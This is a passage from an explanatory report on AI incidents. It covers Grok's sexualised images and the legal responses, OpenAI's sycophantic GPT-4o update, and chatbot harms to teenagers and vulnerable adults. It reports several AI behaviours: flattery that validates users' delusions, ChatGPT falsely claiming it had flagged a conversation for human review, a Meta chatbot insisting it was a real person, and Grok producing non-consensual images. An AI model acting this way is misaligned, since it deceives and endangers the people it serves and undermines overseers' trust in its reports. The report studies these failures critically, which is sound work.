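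xAI may have had too few people working on Grok's safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The staff figure may leave out moderators at X, but such a small team would help explain why xAI so often learned about its failures from the public.

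Grok produced hateful content again after the July repairs. In November 2025, it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs on the site without the permission of the people in them. Many users asked for images of women in bikinis or less, some asked for the same images of children, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI was already selling a "spicy" mode for sexual images and video, so it had good reason to expect such requests.

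The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. Its researchers sorted a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted, with help from an AI tool, and scaled up the result. The New York Times, which counted only sexualised images of women over nine days, reached a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images.

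The CCDH figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample:

23,000 ÷ 4,600,000 × 20,000 = 100

With a count that small, the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, before allowing for mistakes in sorting. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too firm because the figure is a central estimate. CCDH also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images might not meet a legal definition of abuse. CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not say how many of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented. Even with these doubts, the numbers are far too large for a rare failure.

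xAI did not publish a postmortem like the one in July. In mid-January, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, "literally zero". He said that Grok made images only when users asked, that it refused illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results. His denial covered only nudity, while CCDH had counted a much wider range of images, so both could be right. But hacking is a poor explanation for millions of images, since most users just asked.

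xAI's published instructions for Grok prohibited child sexual abuse material, but they also told the model to assume good intent and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Those assumptions may be sensible for a chatbot that discusses novels, but they are risky for one that undresses people in photographs, because a wrong guess about age produces child sexual abuse material.

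### Did the restrictions work?

On 9 January, X stopped non-paying users from making images in public replies. They could still make images through the Grok chatbot inside X, so the change reduced what strangers saw in their feeds more than what people could create. The British government complained that X had made creating unlawful images a premium service.

X went further on 14 January, saying that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing for anyone, paying or not. It also promised to block revealing images in places where they were illegal. This second rule has gaps, because a victim may live in a country that forbids such images while the person making them lives in one that doesn't, and users can disguise their location. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed X's measures but continued the investigation it had opened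 three days earlier.

Nine reporters at the news agency Reuters then tested Grok with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67 per cent. The reporters often told Grok that the person had not consented or would find the picture humiliating, and it often produced the image anyway.

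Nearly 100 requests from one group of reporters cannot give a failure rate for all users, and different wording could explain the fall between the two rounds. But the requests were in plain language, so the failures did not require hacking. Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the same flood of images, so the restrictions had some effect on X itself. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the finding about consent in October without saying when Reuters had run its tests, so readers could easily have taken it as evidence about Grok that autumn.

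In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, and public guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported the same investigation. Some of these images may have dated from before the January rules, so they are better evidence that xAI failed to remove old images than that Grok would still make new ones. In January, 35 attorneys general of American states and territories had asked xAI to delete existing images as well as prevent new ones, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. They also wanted action against the users responsible, and a way for people on X to stop Grok editing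 their pictures.

xAI did go after at least one user. In July, it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, as 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reported. People who make such images are responsible for them, and a lawsuit may deter others. But a company that blames its users, as Microsoft did over Tay, still has to explain why its product did what they asked.

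### Where the inquiries stood in December 2026

Ofcom has to work within a law written mainly for sites where people share things with one another. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, so the case covers X but not the separate Grok service. The case therefore excludes any image that a user makes on Grok's website and never posts on X. Ofcom announced a test of X and Grok in February, using its own accounts and devices.

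On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that staff had found pornography on X that some users could reach without proving their age. X fixed this at once, and the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X by that date, and X would have a chance to respond to one before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

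Other British cases could reach xAI more directly. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own inquiry early in the year, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the case as a test of whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

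The European Commission sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, including some about that summer's antisemitic posts, IT-Online reported. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the site.

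According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. X could reply that a chatbot from another company is a separate service, and the Commission had not settled the point by 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will do much unless the Commission enforces the existing ones.

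French prosecutors moved faster. On 3 February, police and Europol searched X's Paris office in an investigation that covered Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualised images (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In French law, a formal investigation comes well before any trial and is not a finding of guilt.

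Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January within days of the surge of images. Both restored access a few weeks later, after the company promised safeguards.

In the United States, most of the pressure has come through the courts. A proposed class action filed in federal court in California on 23 January accuses xAI of profiting from images it knew were dangerous to women and girls (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). Clubic reported that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing.

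Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Both attorneys general are Democrats (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), although the January letter had support from both parties. Virginia is suing under its consumer protection law for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). It accuses the companies of misleading millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards, so the case will depend partly on what the companies told the public and what they knew at the time.

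## How did OpenAI release a flattering model, and what did it learn?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, is harder to notice than Grok's hateful posts because the user may enjoy it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that told people how smart and wonderful they were. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), Reddit users compared cases in which the model cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it "glazes too much," slang for praising excessively.

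OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday 28 April they began a rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

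### A reward for agreeing

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April update included changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

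One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user shows Finch a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. This modest change in the weights reverses what the model learns. Several smaller changes could have the same effect, even if none looked harmful on its own.

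### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) in areas such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. Tests for invented facts and deception mainly tracked progress and did not block launches. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec listed it as a behaviour for models to avoid.

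The trial with a small number of users was an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. OpenAI looked at users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good, but the test relied on much the same evidence as the training. If a model has learned to win approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement even when the replies are more pleasing but no better. A larger test would have had the same flaw, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

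Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more worried about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Managers weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

OpenAI could have followed up the testers' unease with a specific test for sycophancy before the launch, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The decision to launch is still understandable, because testers' hunches are sometimes wrong and a company that stopped for every one would release very little.

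### Two explanations in four days

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", which had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin" (Willison (2025)), though he found it notable that OpenAI had written about the problem on its news site at all. The post did not mention that testers had doubts or that managers had overruled them.

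In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI named the new reward signal, described the tests and admitted that it had launched the model despite testers' doubts. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the hands-on testers. Some of the extra detail needed investigation, and three days was quick for that, but people at the company had known about the testers' doubts before the release.

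OpenAI also promised changes to how it tests and releases models:

| Promised change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good | Favourable user trials had outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | No release test had measured it |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | Managers had treated it as weaker evidence than numbers |
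| Sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers | Few users could comment directly before launch |
| Improve offline tests and user trials, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Neither kind of test had shown the flattery clearly |
| Announce small updates too, with their known limitations | The release notes had said too little about the changes |

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. Neither change would necessarily reduce flattery, because someone who likes praise may stay satisfied with it for a long time and may choose the personality that provides it.

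### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times account of the episode, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidates for the April update, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them on users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

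Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway. Soon afterwards, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

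This account agrees with OpenAI's second post on the main points: the training gave users' approval too much weight, the trial results looked good, and managers trusted those results over some testers' objections. But the Times describes a clearer warning. Its sources remembered a discussion channel about sycophancy, while OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem without raising a formal objection. The team also had reason to remember its warning as clear, and OpenAI had reason to describe it as vague.

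OpenAI and the Times also describe the role of usage differently. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measured, but explained the launch by saying that users liked the model. The Times reports that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company tracked returning users because they showed that ChatGPT was useful. That is often true, but the figure also includes people who return every day because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and it does not distinguish them from those who return because it is useful.

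The posts also gave an incomplete account of the repair. OpenAI said that the rollback had restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour. The rollback did remove the worst version, but the one it restored, GG from late March, was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

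### Adler's doubts and Allan Brooks's conversations

Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that anything had improved. Steven Adler, who had once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, also doubted the fix. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he argued that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but that their absence was only part of the problem. He also asked what such tests would have shown, a reasonable question given that OpenAI had gone back to GG. He feared that preventing this kind of behaviour might be much harder than people assumed.

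Adler later read the complete ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. In a psychiatric review of such cases, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write that Brooks was 47 and had no psychiatric history. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange ran to over a million words and 300 hours. After about three weeks, Brooks stopped believing in the discovery with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

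Once he realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. It later said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was waiting for a human reviewer. All of this was false, because ChatGPT could not report conversations. Its replies were so convincing that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, asked the company whether it had added that ability. A user who believed such a message might reasonably stop looking for help elsewhere.

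Brooks himself contacted OpenAI several times and described the psychological harm. Adler found the support team's replies largely generic. They included advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the trust and safety team.

Adler also said that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but had not connected them to its safety response. The Times similarly found that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. One conversation cannot show how many false alarms such a classifier would raise across all of ChatGPT, but even a fairly inaccurate one could have flagged someone who spent hundreds of hours on a single subject.

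OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some of these cases led to lawsuits over deaths.

### What the heavy-user study found

OpenAI already had some evidence about heavy use when it released HH, from two studies it had worked on with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published in March 2025. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

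The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. They used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Within each group, some participants chose their own subjects, some discussed a set personal subject each day, and others discussed a set impersonal one. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

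After adjustment for starting scores, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and they socialised less. The link with dependence was the strongest. For the same amount of use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, but the advantage faded among heavier users, so the Times's summary that voice "didn't make a difference" is a little too simple.

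The study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone whose life was getting worse might have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average drop in loneliness over the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

The study also provides little evidence about extreme cases. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. If Brooks's 300 hours fell within his three weeks of delusion, he averaged about 14 hours a day.

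The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. The researchers used automated classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence, without a person reading them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority of respondents saw ChatGPT as a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. People chose whether to answer, so the survey may not represent all users.

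Average scores can hide the harm from a flattering chatbot. If most people use it for tasks like fixing spreadsheets, a serious effect on a few thousand other users will barely change the average.

The safety researchers proposed encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. It had added break reminders by October 2025.

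The critics were right about some of the study's limits, but these were a poor reason to shelve a reminder that users could dismiss. OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of its heaviest users and compared them with the other half. That would have tested the reminder and provided some of the evidence the critics found lacking.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. The Times reported that a team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. However, GPT-5 failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found an improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

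OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The company itself defined what counted as unsatisfactory and measured the reduction. In discussing these figures, Santa Clara University noted Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that "reflect positively upon the company".

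Many users did not want GPT-4o replaced with GPT-5, which they found cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Their complaints are hard to interpret, because a person can miss GPT-4o for its good advice, its flattery or both. OpenAI's survey with MIT had already found that users were sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and that heavy users found such changes slightly more distressing. Removing a flattering model can therefore hurt the people who depend on it most, but keeping it may make them more dependent.

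By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees. He wrote that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.

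Daily use was again an explicit target at OpenAI six months after the company was embarrassed by a version that had done best on that measure. Turley's message doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up safety for growth, since a model can become warmer without becoming more flattering.

### Measuring flattery in 2026

Researchers can measure sycophancy by comparing a model's verdicts with people's. In March 2026, a Stanford team led by Myra Cheng published a study in *Science* in which it gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. Human advisers had approved of the asker's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 49 percentage points higher, according to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026). The team also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where most commenters had blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them, which is probably more often than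 the commenters were wrong.

The team ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. A trial that scores models on approval and repeat visits would therefore tend to favour the model that gave worse advice, as happened with HH.

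Developers report progress on flattery, but outside results are less encouraging. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, with slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising. In November, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* described a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown. A company's claim that its latest model flatters less than its last one can be true even though models in general still flatter far more than people do.

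OpenAI publishes scores for some related problems. In its tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for models released in August, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which went to Plus and Pro subscribers. The figures below are the shares of replies that broke OpenAI's policies, calculated from its scores.

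| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

OpenAI made these conversations difficult on purpose, so bad replies should be much rarer in normal use. The tests also do not measure flattery itself, and the August report has no separate section on sycophancy. A model could praise a terrible business plan and still get a perfect score, as long as it did not encourage the user to depend on it.

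For Sol, only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects. In May 2025, it had promised to block launches over warning signs like this even when user trials looked good. Unlike the 2025 trials, the 2026 trials looked for harmful replies and not just for signs that users were happy. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of the total, so a trial could easily miss a modest increase. OpenAI published the poor result and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. According to OpenAI, its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, which came out four weeks later, did better than Sol on all three subjects.

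## What changed after deaths and harm to children?

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, was already defending a similar case. Reuters also exposed internal rules at Meta that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. All three companies soon changed what teenagers could do with their chatbots. In October, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the tests it runs before each release.

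Most of what the public knows about the deaths comes from the families' lawsuits, which quote short passages from conversations that ran for weeks or months. The companies have confirmed some of it. Judges have mostly ruled on whether a case can go ahead, and at that stage they assume the family's account is true, so their rulings don't establish what caused a death.

### Character.AI and the free-speech defence

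Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she accused it of sexually and emotionally abusing her son through its chatbots and so causing his death. She also sued Google, which had paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought the company's founders back to Google.

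Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, covers a chatbot's replies because users have a right to receive them, just as they have a right to read a disturbing novel. This defence could have ended many such lawsuits before the families saw any internal documents.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The company could still raise its users' rights again later. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

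Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The judge's distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a chatbot, because much of the design work is deciding how the model should talk. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a character that post-training has made affectionate could count as either design or ideas.

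Conway's ruling was an early decision by one trial judge, and no appeal court reviewed it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements spared the families a trial but also meant that no court decided what had caused Sewell's death or what the company's staff had known.

By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the change in October 2025, limited teenagers to two hours a day at first, and ended these conversations for them completely by 25 November. Giella quotes the company describing these steps as "more conservative than our peers" in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That was fair, since OpenAI and Meta still let teenagers talk to their chatbots. But the ban came a year after Garcia sued,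 and until then Character.AI had described its service as safe for users aged 13 and over. Futurism's reporters had meanwhile found characters on the site devoted to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, all open to minors.

The ban was an age limit, so it protected only the teenagers Character.AI could identify. It did not change the characters, which adults could still use.

### What the Raine family alleges and what OpenAI admits

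Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death (Fortune, 2025), and that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody at the company intervened. In October, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules before he died, telling models to continue conversations about self-harm that they had previously been required to refuse.

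In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid users to bypass safeguards and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he began using it. It filed the full conversations under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's excerpts against them.

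The argument about permission is weak because OpenAI had no system at the time for estimating users' ages, so the rule depended on teenagers choosing to obey it. The 100 referrals are better evidence for the company, but they don't contradict the family's account, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous reply in between.

OpenAI had described almost exactly this fault in a blog post on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The company was describing ChatGPT in general and did not say that this had happened to Adam. The admission was still important because a person in a long crisis is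 likely to have long conversations. The weakness was also well known by then, and Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations two and a half years earlier because long ones went wrong.

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more lawsuits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One of the seven was Allan Brooks, the Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery.

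### Meta's written rules

The complaints against Character.AI and OpenAI concern chatbots that allegedly behaved in ways their makers did not want, whereas Meta's own rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Reuters reported on the rules on 14 August 2025. They were in an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should accept when training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

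Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them, and it declined to provide the new version of the document.

"Wrong" is a weak explanation for a passage that several departments had approved. If a model had produced the same romantic reply by accident, a reviewer following this document would have passed it, and training would have made such replies more likely. The problem is clear even without proof of what a chatbot told a particular child. The public knows less about how many children received such replies, because the rule permitting them does not show how often they occurred.

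Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, cited the document that month in a letter to AI companies. According to BABL AI's *California AG to AI Industry*, they told the companies "Don't hurt kids" and objected that the document let chatbots flirt with children as young as eight.

Reuters also found that the document did not stop chatbots from claiming to be real people. Rules for teenagers would not have helped a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address, but he fell on the way and died.

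At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. They could still use its general assistant. Two of the three companies had therefore concluded, at least for a time, that they could not make AI characters safe enough for minors.

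### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT and introduced parental controls in September 2025 to help supervise them. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents cannot read the conversations by default. If software and then trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to protect the child.

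The teenager has to agree to link the accounts. This respects their privacy, and a company probably couldn't find the right parent otherwise. But a teenager who is hiding something from their parents has a reason to refuse, so the alerts may be least likely to reach the families who most need them.

In January 2026, OpenAI began widely using age prediction, which does not require anyone's consent. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as their stated age, how long their account has existed and what times of day they use it. Users classified as minors get a version of ChatGPT with less graphic content and no sexual, romantic or violent role-play. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as a minor, but adults can remove the restrictions by proving their age.

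When its software is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI defaults to the teenage version, because a child who gets the adult version may come to harm, while an adult who gets the teenage version is only inconvenienced. Some adults therefore have to provide a selfie or an identity document to get the adult version back. The default doesn't help when the software is confident but wrong, which can also happen.

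In the same period, OpenAI began sending the parts of a conversation that showed acute distress to models it thought would handle them better. The routing also applied to adults, who made up most of the plaintiffs in the November lawsuits.

### How OpenAI counted users in crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal intent, 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The shares were much smaller when measured by messages, with about 0.05 per cent containing any sign, explicit or implied, of suicidal thoughts.

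To make the estimates, OpenAI worked with clinicians to define in writing each kind of distress and what counts as a good or bad reply, then searched real conversations for the signs. Nobody diagnosed the users. A search on that scale has to rely largely on software, and even very accurate software can give misleading results when the events are so rare.

Suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users really do show signs of suicidal intent, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest:

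1,200,000 + 0.001 × 798,800,000 ≈ 2,000,000

The company would then report 2 million people, two-thirds more than the true number, even though its classifier was right about 99.9 per cent of the users who were not in danger. The classifier can also miss people in danger, because some say nothing explicit. The estimate is therefore evidence only that the number is probably in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

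OpenAI also tested its October update to GPT-5 on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model followed OpenAI's rules 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who compared its replies about suicide with GPT-4o's found 52 per cent fewer bad ones. OpenAI said the updated model also stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations, which it had admitted in August were a weakness.

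These are large improvements, and the clinicians' results are more credible than a score the company gives itself. But OpenAI chose the clinicians, and they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Any comparison of OpenAI's results with an outsider's needs to account for this.

### What outside testers found in October 2026

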